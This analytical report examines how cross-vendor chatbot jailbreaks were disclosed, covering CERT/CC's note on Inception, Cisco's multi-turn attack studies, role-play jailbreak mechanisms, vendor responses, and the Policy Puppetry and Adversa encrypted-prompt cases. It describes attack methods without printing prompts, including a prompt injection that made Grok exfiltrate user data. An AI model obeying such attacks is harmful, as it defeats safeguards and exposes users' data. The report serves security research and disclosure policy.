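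*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang and Conley, 2025), a later study by two researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. It tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each from a different company. On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. Gemma's low rate is hard to interpret because the model is very small and may sometimes have failed to follow the attack.

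Conley and Chang repeated the comparison in *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), testing 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on lowered Grok's rate to 43.47%. Success rates were higher for multi-turn attacks than for single prompts on Gemini 3 Pro (73.35% versus 18.10%), GPT-5.4 (24.68% versus 2.74%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16% versus 2.19%).

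Cybersecurity Dive quotes the researchers as concluding that the pattern they had documented in open models "holds in closed ones". It held for most of the closed models, but all three of Amazon's were more vulnerable to single prompts than to multi-turn attacks. Closed models also seem to have been considerably harder to break. The median success rate for multi-turn attacks works out at about 67% for the eight open models and 16% for the 15 closed ones, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different sets of prompts.

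No model in either study stopped every multi-turn attack, so the kind of attack CERT/CC described in 2025 was still a problem for every company tested a year later. However, Cisco's figures don't measure whether an attack transfers between models, because its attacker could adapt to each model's replies and might have needed quite different conversations to defeat Grok and Claude. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and hidden instructions that a finished chatbot may have, and chose many of their prompts for being difficult to resist. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often an attack on a consumer service would work.

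### Whether each model is separately weak to role play

A simpler explanation for the April note is that eight companies may each have separately failed to defend their chatbots well enough against role-play attacks. The same prompt would then work on all eight without a shared flaw. Chatbots have to be able to adopt a character because users want stories, rehearsed interviews and practice conversations. Role play was already a familiar way to attack chatbots, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreaks, puts it among the most used approaches.

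The differences between models favour this account, because a weakness that every model had inherited to the same degree would not vary so much. In Cisco's closed-model tests, role play was the most successful of five multi-turn strategies, at 29.89% overall, but within every strategy, success rates against the most and least exposed models differed by at least 79 percentage points. In the open-weight study, role play succeeded 92.44% of the time on Mistral Large-2 and 19.80% on Gemma. Models from one company can also differ. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasion worked on 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

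Experiments on what role play does inside a model suggest the opposite. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on harmful requests, both alone and wrapped in a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the unwrapped requests, but between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones, averaged over four versions of the wrapping.

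The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference between the two in the model's internal states. When role play had overcome a refusal, this difference kept 75% to 80% of its normal strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% at the point where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at that point. It seems that the models still detected that the request was harmful, but that this had too little influence on the answer. Editing the internal states just before the answer could restore the refusals, which suggests that the weakened difference was part of the cause.

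The same pattern appeared in separately developed models, which is hard to put down to coincidence. In the Llama and Qwen tests, the plain prompts included a standard opening instruction that the wrapped ones lacked, so role play alone may not explain the fall in refusals. Gemma showed the pattern too, and in its tests the two conditions matched. In further tests that kept the opening instruction constant, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the parts of the wrapping reinforced one another. Adding a scenario to the answer instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4. This agrees with CERT/CC's remark that Inception works by layering context, although none of the four wrappings was Inception.

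Both accounts are probably right about different things. Models seem to share a susceptibility to fictional framing because of how they learn, while the number of attacks that get through depends on what each company has done to stop them. The April note cannot show how much each factor contributed because it gives no success rates.

By the summer of 2026, the companies' own defences clearly made a large difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report FAR.AI's tests of combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques. The techniques included role play and fictional stories, and most were adapted from public sources. The team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-designed ones, and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the expert-designed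 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the tests measure resistance to common methods, not security in general.

Timm and colleagues wrote new versions of the techniques because they expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts. They think the underlying mechanism still works in new prompts after the original wording has stopped working. A company that blocked the exact prompts in the finders' reports in response to CERT/CC's note could therefore have stopped both reported jailbreaks and still been vulnerable to a rewritten version of Inception.

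## What each company was told, and what it answered

Only one company replied on the record, so it is hard to establish whether any of them blocked the two jailbreaks. CERT/CC's April note has entries for seven vendors. The table shows what those entries contain and adds a last row for Microsoft, whose Copilot CERT/CC names as affected by both jailbreaks.

| Company (service) | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication | Status for Inception | Status for Liddle's method | Vendor statement |
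|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not Affected | Unknown | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Google (Gemini) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
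| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |

CERT/CC marks no vendor as Affected, although its description lists eight services as affected by Inception and seven by Liddle's method. It gives both Meta and Google the status Unknown for Liddle's method, even though the description lists Gemini as affected and does not list Meta AI. CERT/CC last updated all seven entries on 25 April, the day of publication. The 29 April revision evidently did not change them, and no company has added a statement since.

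### Seven weeks' notice for some, seventeen days for X

CERT/CC's default 45-day period, counted from 6 March, ended on 20 April. CERT/CC published on 25 April, so the first five companies had five days more than the default. Counted separately, the period would have ended on 2 May for Meta and 23 May for X, so Meta had a week less than the default and X had four weeks less. CERT/CC evidently used one deadline for the whole case, which is defensible when one note covers every company, because an extension for the last company would have delayed the warning about all the others.

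The short notice mostly affected X. DeepSeek, the only company whose response time is known, took 21 days to answer. At that pace X would have answered on 29 April, four days after publication. CERT/CC usually sends vendors a draft a week or two before it publishes, so if it did so here, X saw the draft between three and ten days after first hearing of the problem. That would have left X very little time to reproduce two jailbreaks, decide whether it considered them security flaws and get a public statement approved.

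CERT/CC does not explain the later dates. The finders may have tried some chatbots later than others, which would fit Meta fairly well because Meta AI is also the only service missing from the list for Liddle's method. For X, trouble finding the right contact seems at least as likely. CERT/CC's entry is for the social network X, but Grok's developer is xAI, which had bought X less than two weeks before the notice. X's security staff might have had to forward a message to a different team in the newly merged company.

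### Microsoft's missing entry

Microsoft's lack of an entry is odder than a late notification date, because CERT/CC's default status also covers vendors it never managed to contact. CERT/CC could therefore have listed Microsoft even if it had sent no notice. Without an entry, there is no notification date, and readers cannot tell whether Microsoft learned before publication that the note would name Copilot.

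CERT/CC probably knew whom to contact at Microsoft, which has run a security response centre for decades and is among the companies CERT/CC deals with most routinely. It may have thought of Copilot as a downstream product of OpenAI, whose models Copilot largely used, and expected a notice to OpenAI to be enough. That assumption would be doubtful for a jailbreak, because Microsoft adds its own filters and instructions to the models, and a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT would not necessarily reach Copilot.

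CERT/CC may also have added Copilot late. In both lists it is indented under Claude, as though it were an Anthropic product. This is obviously a formatting error, perhaps made when Copilot was inserted into a finished list, but it is weak evidence of a late addition. Microsoft could equally have corresponded with CERT/CC by another route and never received an entry.

### DeepSeek's argument

After internal discussion, DeepSeek replied that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example were hallucinations, meaning text the model made up, and that no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the matter a "traditional jailbreak attack", which it explained as getting past security restrictions through specific contexts, and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It promised to keep improving the model's protections.

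The first part of DeepSeek's answer responds to an accusation that CERT/CC did not publish. CERT/CC does not claim in the note that either jailbreak exposes a system prompt, the hidden instructions a vendor gives a chatbot before the user's conversation begins. The example that DeepSeek received must have shown its chatbot apparently revealing such instructions. CERT/CC may have dropped the point because of DeepSeek's answer, or may never have thought it important.

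DeepSeek is almost certainly right about the parameters. They are billions of numbers inside the model, which cannot look them up and recite them, so any it lists in a conversation are very probably invented. The system prompt could be real, because the model receives it as text and can repeat it. The Hacker News, a security news site, mentions another recent attack that extracts system prompts in its article on the note. DeepSeek could compare the chatbot's output with the real prompt, and presumably did. An outsider could only ask for the prompt again in several new conversations and see whether the same text came back, since invented text would probably vary. Neither DeepSeek nor CERT/CC published either check.

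Even if DeepSeek is right on both counts, the absence of a leak shows that the flaw was "not architectural" only if an architectural flaw would have to involve a leak. DeepSeek doesn't define the word. It may have meant a fault in how the service is built, such as a path by which users can reach data they should not see, rather than a weakness in what the model has learned to refuse. In that sense the conclusion is reasonable, but it does not contradict CERT/CC, which never called the flaw architectural but called it systemic, because nearly the same wording worked on rival chatbots. DeepSeek does not discuss other companies' products in its reply, which it wrote four weeks before publication, and it may not have known how many of them were involved.

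DeepSeek's reply also does not deny that the jailbreak worked. Its phrase about bypassing restrictions through specific contexts fairly summarizes Inception, although the company does not use that name. The phrase is also close to CERT/CC's own definition of a vulnerability. Under CERT/CC's rules, an acknowledgement like this supports a status of "Affected", the opposite of the status printed above the reply.

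DeepSeek most likely chose "Not Affected" itself, and CERT/CC let it stand, as it usually does. But CERT/CC must have thought it had some evidence that DeepSeek was affected, because it named DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. CERT/CC could have added a comment under the statement to explain the disagreement, but it did not.

DeepSeek's view was not unusual in the industry. Gleave wrote in 2026 that most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so DeepSeek may have been the only company to put in writing what several others thought. CERT/CC's later guidance recommends the status "Unknown" for such disagreements over definitions. That status would have made DeepSeek's entry accurate without weakening its argument.

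The entry is also misleading because the label at the top reads Not Affected, although DeepSeek's status for Liddle's method is Unknown. Anyone who scans the labels will conclude that neither jailbreak concerned DeepSeek, when the company had cleared itself of only one. Its statement refers to a single report and a single example, which suggests that DeepSeek may have been answering just one of the two finders.

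The trade press differed on whether to list DeepSeek among the affected services, and the note contains support for both versions. The Hacker News listed seven services as open to the jailbreaks, including Copilot but not DeepSeek. Cyber Security News' *New Inception Jailbreak Attack Bypasses ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, & Copilot* named DeepSeek in its headline.

### What a program finds in the CSAF file

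The contradiction is harder for a program to handle than for a journalist. For example, a company that lets its staff use ChatGPT and DeepSeek might run software that collects CSAF advisories and checks them against a list of the products the company uses.

The software first reads which products the advisory names. CERT/CC's file for the April note names only "DeepSeek Products", so the software reports nothing about ChatGPT. It then reads each product's status for each vulnerability. The file lists DeepSeek's product as "known_not_affected" for Inception and gives no status to any product for Liddle's method. The company's security staff would therefore see DeepSeek's chatbot reported as unaffected and get no alert about ChatGPT.

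The title of the first vulnerability in that same file lists Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as services whose guardrails an attacker can bypass with Inception. The file includes the full list of eight services, but as running text, which software of this kind does not use for matching. CERT/CC also gives both vulnerabilities the same identifier, VU#667211, without the endings .1 and .2 that distinguish them on the web page. A program that files results by identifier could easily attach DeepSeek's "Not Affected" status to both jailbreaks.

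The missing names and January's empty product list have the same cause. CERT/CC's files cannot record the status Unknown. CERT/CC admits this in a notice in the file and refers readers to the vendors' own statements. It could have kept the other six names in the file by using the CSAF standard's label for products still under investigation. The label doesn't fit exactly, because a vendor with the status Unknown may not be investigating anything, but a customer's software would at least have found ChatGPT and flagged it for a person to check.

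The arrangement also gives companies an incentive not to reply. If Anthropic had acknowledged the jailbreaks and said it had fixed them, the correct status would have been Affected, and software would have reported only Claude as vulnerable. By sending nothing, Anthropic stayed out of the file. There's no evidence that any company reasoned this way, and most people deciding whether to answer CERT/CC have probably never opened a CSAF file. Still, the equivalent file in January was empty, while the April file contained a wrong answer because one company replied.

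### No CVE identifier and no score

CERT/CC also publishes a machine-readable version of the note, in JSON, but it fills few of these gaps. Its list of CVE identifiers is empty, as are all the fields for severity scores, affected systems, workarounds and resolution. The last three are apparently blank because CERT/CC puts the whole text of the note in the overview field, so a program that looked for a remedy in the workarounds or resolution field would find none.

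CERT/CC gave the jailbreaks no severity score because it no longer scored flaws of any kind. It described their severity only in words, which software that ranks flaws by score cannot use. It called the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, which may have given the companies little reason to hurry if the notices they received contained a similar description.

CERT/CC does not say whether it considered assigning any CVE identifiers, and it is unclear how many the case would have needed. Assigning one per jailbreak would reflect CERT/CC's view that the companies shared a weakness, while assigning one per service would treat the failures as separate and let each company record its own fix.

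### The claim that companies changed their services

Under "Solution", CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors have provided statements on the issue" and have altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. The note contains no other evidence that any company acted, and the vendor entries do not support this claim.

CERT/CC's sentence is literally true only if at least two affected vendors made statements and changes. The vendor entries contain only one statement, from a vendor that CERT/CC marks Not Affected, and it promises future improvement without mentioning any change already made. CERT/CC names no company in the sentence and describes no change. It also refers to "the jailbreak", although the note covers two, so it is unclear whether anyone had dealt with the other one.

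On the most charitable reading, the sentence is accurate and the entries are incomplete, because several companies replied in some form other than a statement for publication. OpenAI had done this three months earlier, when CERT/CC quoted its spokesperson under "Solution" while OpenAI's entry showed no statement. In April, companies could have e-mailed CERT/CC or messaged it privately on VINCE, and may have asked it not to quote them. They could also have written to the finders directly, since CERT/CC normally passes on finders' contact details and in this case linked both men's e-mail addresses in the published acknowledgements. Microsoft might have been one of these companies, because it could have talked to CERT/CC without having an entry.

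In January, CERT/CC printed a comment from OpenAI, but in April it printed nothing from any company except DeepSeek. Every other company may have declined to be quoted, though OpenAI had been willing in January, and its comment then had committed it to very little.

Other readings are less favourable to CERT/CC. Its analysts or the finders may have noticed that the prompts had stopped working and concluded that the companies had acted. That would explain the mention of altered services but not of statements, and a single failed attempt would be weak evidence that a service had been altered. Or the sentence may be a loose generalisation from DeepSeek's reply. It could even have been drafted in the expectation of statements that never came, then left uncorrected in both later revisions.

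The first reading is probably the best, given the precedent, but there is little evidence for it. Cyber Security News also wrote that affected vendors had begun issuing statements and putting mitigations in place, and gave DeepSeek as an example. This looks like a paraphrase of CERT/CC's sentence and adds no independent support. The Hacker News included no comment from any of the companies.

### Silence and inaction

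An entry with no statement is fairly poor evidence of how a company communicated with CERT/CC, and almost no evidence of whether it fixed its chatbot. A company can change its service without announcing it, so one that blocked both jailbreaks in March could have the same entry as one that never read the notice. DeepSeek answered within three weeks, but nothing in the record shows that it changed its chatbot.

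The six blank entries also deserve different weights, and OpenAI's deserves the least. CERT/CC had been in contact with the company since December and had published its comment in January, five weeks before the new notice, so the notice very likely reached someone who knew what it was. OpenAI's April entry is identical to its January one, which appeared when the company had already replied and done some work on the problem. X had too little time for its silence to mean much. Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI had 50 days, and Meta had 38, so they have no comparable excuse. DeepSeek managed a short answer in three weeks. But the four companies' entries establish only that they supplied no text for publication, before or after the note came out.

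They may have had mundane reasons for not making a public statement. Where a company's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, a report from CERT/CC can reach a security team that has no procedure for it and no authority over how the model is trained. A statement would also have been of limited use to customers, who had nothing to install. For ordinary software, statements are useful largely because they tell people which version is safe, and none of these companies could have offered that.

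The finders could supply some of the information missing from the note, since they know whether any company wrote to them. Kuszmar wrote about the subject again in IEEE Spectrum in July 2026, but the AInauten News summary of his article does not cover how the companies answered his reports. Dated results from the original prompts, run many times on each of the eight services before 6 March and again after 25 April, would be more useful. A sharp fall in the success rate at a company with a blank entry would show that it had acted without saying so, provided that its rivals' rates had not fallen in the same way for unrelated reasons, such as a new model release.

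## Cross-vendor jailbreaks disclosed without CERT/CC

Four other disclosures of AI chatbot attacks in 2025 and 2026 were made without a CERT/CC note, and comparing them gives some idea of what CERT/CC's involvement added. Two came from HiddenLayer and Adversa AI, companies that sell protection for AI systems. Another came from researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and the fourth from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new models soon after release.

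| Finder and date | Vendors told beforehand | Answers | Known fixes | What the finder published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 24 April 2025 | None mentioned | None reported | None reported | The technique, with working prompts |
| Ben-Gurion University, May 2025 | Several, all unnamed | Some silent, others said it was out of scope | None reported | General findings, no prompts |
| Pliny, July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | An announcement, with the method withheld |
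| Adversa AI, 20 August 2026 | xAI on 3 June, but not Google | xAI acknowledged the report, then went silent | None at xAI by 19 August; Gemini improved for unknown reasons | The technique, without working prompts |

### Policy Puppetry and the case for not waiting

HiddenLayer published the Policy Puppetry jailbreak the day before CERT/CC's April note. The attacker disguises a forbidden request as a system's configuration rules and sets it in a fictional scene. According to TechSpective's *One prompt can bypass every major LLM's safeguards* (2025), the researchers first found a prompt that worked very well on ChatGPT and were surprised that it also worked on practically every other model. The prompt needed small adjustments for some newer models.

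*Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), HiddenLayer's summary of the work, lists the affected models by version, which CERT/CC did not do for its two jailbreaks. The models come from eight companies, seven of which are also on CERT/CC's list for Inception. HiddenLayer names Alibaba's Qwen but not Grok. The company was inconsistent about how many models the technique affected. It claimed in the title of its technical post to bypass all major models, and SecurityWeek repeated the claim in *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, but Sestito wrote "nearly all".

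Neither the technical post nor Sestito's summary mentions telling any vendor before publication. HiddenLayer may have told vendors privately, but a security company that had waited for them to act would normally say so. It knew how disclosure usually works, because it had been able to assign CVE identifiers itself since December 2023 (HiddenLayer, 2023).

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy*, which is undated and may have read differently in April 2025, sets a 60-day period before publication, or 45 days if the vendor does not respond. HiddenLayer can't have given OpenAI that long to deal with the attack on GPT-4.1, one of the models on its list, because OpenAI had released the model only ten days before HiddenLayer published. Perhaps HiddenLayer did not think the policy covered jailbreaks, since much of the policy's wording concerns software, patches and maintainers.

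Sestito's account of why the flaw is hard to fix could justify publishing at once, because if vendors can't fix a flaw, waiting for them only delays the warning to their customers. Retraining can make a model worse at legitimate tasks and still leave it open to other tricks, and removing the relevant material from the training data has proved infeasible for other kinds of unwanted content.

But Sestito then recommends HiddenLayer's own monitoring product, which runs outside the model and monitors for malicious prompts. If such a product can catch Policy Puppetry, a few weeks' notice would have let the vendors put a similar filter in front of their chatbots before the working prompts were public. Sestito warns that attackers now have a "point-and-shoot approach" that works against any model, but they have it partly because HiddenLayer had just published it.

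HiddenLayer had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. It sells outside protection, which is easier to market if an attack works on every vendor's model and no vendor can fix it. In TechSpective's article, HiddenLayer's chief executive, Chris Sestito, calls on businesses and governments to adopt "dedicated AI security solutions". Anyone could try the published prompts, so this interest is no reason to doubt that the attack worked, but it is a reason to be more sceptical of the claim that vendors could do little about it.

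CERT/CC could have helped here with little extra effort. It had already sent notices about Inception to six of the eight companies on HiddenLayer's list, and learning of a third technique that worked on the same chatbots might have led some of them to look beyond the exact prompts they had received. The main drawback for HiddenLayer would have been delay. If it had reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 24 April, the default 45 days would have ended on 8 June, and someone else could have published something similar before then. HiddenLayer might also have disliked the resulting note. CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks it handled as low in severity, whereas Sestito writes that anyone with a keyboard can now ask how to enrich uranium or make anthrax.

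### An old jailbreak that still worked

The Ben-Gurion researchers did try to tell the vendors. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many of the leading models they tried, including commercial ones. They then developed a more comprehensive version, which worked on nearly all the models they tested and got answers to almost any question.

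The team contacted several leading companies, some through bug bounty programmes and some directly. Several never replied, and others said this kind of flaw was outside their programmes' scope and suggested another reporting channel.

A company that gives the second answer may still want to read jailbreak reports, even if it won't pay for them. Fire and colleagues do not say whether they tried the other channels or what happened if they did. They also give no dates, so the companies that never replied may have had months to respond or only a few days. Because the paper names no companies, none can dispute its account, and readers cannot tell which chatbots were still vulnerable.

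The complaint is believable. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a study from later in 2025, cites earlier research in which people who reported flaws complained of slow responses, arguments over severity and little feedback. The study adds that academic researchers have met inconsistent procedures and even hostility. Kuszmar's difficulty in reaching OpenAI a few months earlier fits this pattern.

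Some researchers see no point in notifying companies about methods that are already public. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study unconnected with the company Adversa AI, reports successful jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author told none of the three before publishing, reasoning that the general approaches were widely known and the work had identified no new technical vulnerability. The author withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers.

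Vendors evidently do not fix every jailbreak that becomes public. In the Ben-Gurion results, a method that had been on Reddit for seven months still worked on many leading models. Vendors may have missed the post, failed to find a fix, or thought it unimportant. A report with evidence that the method worked on a particular model would at least have ensured that the vendor knew about it. It would also have given vendors an early look at the improved version, which was not on Reddit.

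Even so, a long confidential period would have been hard to justify. Attackers already had the main idea, so secrecy could protect only the improvements to it. Notifying developers achieves even less for models that anyone can download. Fire and colleagues point out that no company can patch a copy on someone else's computer, so a developer can only improve the next version.

CERT/CC would probably have helped most by creating a public record. Even a note as incomplete as the April one would have listed the companies, shown when most of them were told and given them a place to reply. CERT/CC could also have tried to warn businesses that build products on the downloadable models. But the researchers would have given up some control over timing, and they might have spent time on a report that CERT/CC then declined because the core method was already public.

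### Pliny's withheld method

In July 2026, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak and withheld the method for a disclosure period. It is unclear whether he told any companies and, if so, which ones, how he reached them, and whether any of them answered or changed their models.

By contrast, a year earlier, in August 2025, Pliny had announced on X that he had jailbroken OpenAI's GPT-OSS models almost as soon as they came out. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) notes that he chose to go public rather than submit his findings to OpenAI, which had launched a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in those models.

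The change may not mean that Pliny had come to support coordinated disclosure. GPT-OSS is a family of downloadable models, so delaying disclosure would have achieved little. A delay is more useful for a chatbot that the vendor runs itself.

A disclosure period also does little good unless the vendors have the details. If Pliny sent them the method, he followed the main steps of coordinated disclosure, except that he announced the flaw early. If he kept it to himself, the companies didn't have the details they needed to work on a fix, and the delay only postponed the danger.

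The early announcement is also risky, because other people then know there is something to find. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July 2026, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks, often within hours. The institute had privileged access to the model before its release, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer, but perhaps not longer than a typical disclosure period. However, a public announcement puts pressure on vendors who might ignore a private message.

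The institute's jailbreaks were "universal" in that they worked across many requests to a single model, while HiddenLayer used the word for a prompt that also worked on many companies' models. A finder needs to notify several vendors only about the second kind, so a coordinator would save much effort only in that case.

When nobody else can check a claim, a coordinator would be most useful as a neutral tester. A month before the July announcement, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic disputed the claim. CERT/CC could have tested the July method in private, confirmed which models it worked on and recorded when each vendor received it. The public would then have had more evidence than the word of either side.

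Pliny needed less help than Kuszmar reaching companies. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he said AI companies or their partners had already contacted him and were impressed by his work. He also said he did contract work, including some red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Publicity could bring him more of that work, so he too had some commercial interest in announcing his discoveries.

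Some independent jailbreakers would object that CERT/CC is free to share a method with its government sponsors before publication, but Pliny could probably have reported to CERT/CC under his pseudonym.

### Grok, still exposed after eleven weeks

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, 2026) describes two quite different uses of the same technique. The attacker hides instructions in encrypted text, which a chatbot's filters cannot read, and gets the chatbot to decrypt and obey them. Adversa's disclosure has the clearest timeline of the four.

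The technique worked as a prompt injection on Grok and as a jailbreak on Gemini. If a user asked Grok to summarise the attacker's web page, the attacker could receive the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation, without the user being warned. Gemini users could use the jailbreak to get instructions for an incendiary weapon.

Adversa also got Gemini to reveal its system instructions and checked whether the text was genuine, a step missing from DeepSeek's dispute with CERT/CC. The text stayed consistent across repeated extractions and matched a version other researchers had published, so it is unlikely to be a hallucination.

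Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on Grok on 19 August. Adversa published its findings the next day, 78 days after its first report, but left out the working prompts.

Two news articles covered the case, but neither adds much independent evidence. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) says that Adversa received no response from xAI, omitting the acknowledgement in June. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, a news report from the same month, says that Grok was still leaking data when the article was published. That would confirm Adversa's result if the writer tested Grok, but the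 statement may rest on Adversa's findings.

The acknowledgement makes xAI look worse, if anything. Short notice could explain the silence over Grok in 2025, but this time someone at xAI had received the report, and the company had eleven weeks. The flaw also seems easier to limit than an ordinary jailbreak. Adversa argues that vendors can change the software around the model instead of the model itself, for example by asking users to confirm before a chatbot contacts an unfamiliar web address.

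Adversa did not tell Google about the flaw because, it says, Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. Such an exclusion mostly means that the finder should not expect payment or a formal response. Adversa could still have sent Google a message, although SecurityWeek writes that the researchers "could not disclose" the flaw. The attack's success rate on Gemini nevertheless fell sharply between June and August. Adversa does not know whether new filters, a new model version or both were responsible, and it publishes no success rates for either chatbot.

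Google's exclusion is awkward because the same technique can jailbreak a chatbot or steal data. Adversa demonstrated only the jailbreak on Gemini, but Google might have wanted to check whether a web page could use the technique against Gemini's users, as one did against Grok's. Adversa never sent Google a report it could have used for that check.

If CERT/CC had coordinated the disclosure, Google would probably have received the details in June and could have judged for itself whether the problem was in scope. Publication might also have come sooner. Counted from 3 June, the default 45 days would have ended on 18 July, a month before Adversa's post. Users could have learned then that asking Grok to summarise an unfamiliar web page might expose their conversation.

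It is much less certain that CERT/CC could have got xAI to fix the problem, since its 2025 notice about Grok had drawn no public statement from the company. Publishing earlier without a fix would also have given attackers the idea a month sooner, even if the note had left out the working prompts. But xAI had made no visible progress by late August, so waiting that month seems to have helped Grok's users very little.

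Adversa, like HiddenLayer, had something to sell: its post advertises a security platform for AI coding agents and reports that the platform stopped the same attack in Adversa's own test. Adversa handled disclosure more carefully than HiddenLayer, because it gave xAI long notice and withheld the prompts. Withholding the prompts makes its technical claims harder for outsiders to verify, but CERT/CC could have tested them without making the attack public.

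## What AI companies' disclosure policies say about jailbreaks

Of the seven companies with an entry in the April note, only DeepSeek supplied a statement. The other six companies' written rules explain only part of their silence. OpenAI and Google excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounties in 2025, so their security teams may have thought CERT/CC's notice was outside their responsibilities. Anthropic's silence is harder to explain, because it was asking for jailbreak reports and paying for some of them. A bounty's scope also doesn't prevent a company from answering a coordinator.

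### A survey of 264 AI vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines how 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies treat AI flaws. It appears to be a revised version of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

The team took its vendors from lists of products in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. It looked for each vendor's policy in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bounty platforms and through web searches, and found 168 documents. Some offered a paid bounty, some invited reports without offering money, and some gave little more than a contact address. The team then searched the documents for AI terms and labelled 422 passages by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely,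 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement. For vendors that mentioned AI flaws, the team also compared archived versions of their policies up to August 2025.

The study found no reporting channel at 96 vendors (36%), while 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks. The 36% figure is a poor guide to the companies in the April note, because only 8% of generative model providers had no channel. Of those providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws.

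Vendors were much more willing to accept some AI flaws than others. For five of these flaws, the table shows how many times the team found each one in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

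Only hallucination had a lower acceptance rate than jailbreaking. The numbers are small, so the rate for jailbreaks would change considerably if two or three companies changed their policies. The rates also exclude most of the 264 vendors, because they took no position.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The first consists of 46 vendors that clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of these encourage such reports, 29 add AI to their existing rules, and eight send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing. Another 115 vendors are silent about AI, although 49 of them use a bounty platform that offers finders a category for AI flaws. The remaining 103 are classed as restrictive, mostly because they have no visible channel; only seven expressly refuse AI reports. The counts are slightly inconsistent, because the 46 clarifying vendors and the seven refusing ones make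 53, five more than the 48 reported to mention AI flaws.

The profiles also don't reliably indicate how a company treats jailbreaks. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic are among the nine active supporters, yet Google rejects jailbreak reports. OpenAI is in the group with a separate channel.

A study of policy texts cannot establish how a company handles the reports it receives. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. A company with an encouraging policy could also leave reports unread. Ten vendors run private programmes whose scope outsiders cannot see, and the study did not cover companies' internal testing. Rules written for individual people who report flaws also do not show how a company handles a notice from CERT/CC.

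### The eight companies in 2025 and 2026

The record of what the eight companies in the April note told finders about jailbreaks is uneven. It is fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company (service) | Position in 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Outside the public bounty; separate feedback form; invitation-only biology campaigns from July | Outside the public safety bounty, with case-by-case exceptions; occasional private campaigns |
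| Anthropic (Claude) | Outside the ordinary disclosure programme; separate e-mail address; invitation-only bounties for universal jailbreaks | HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
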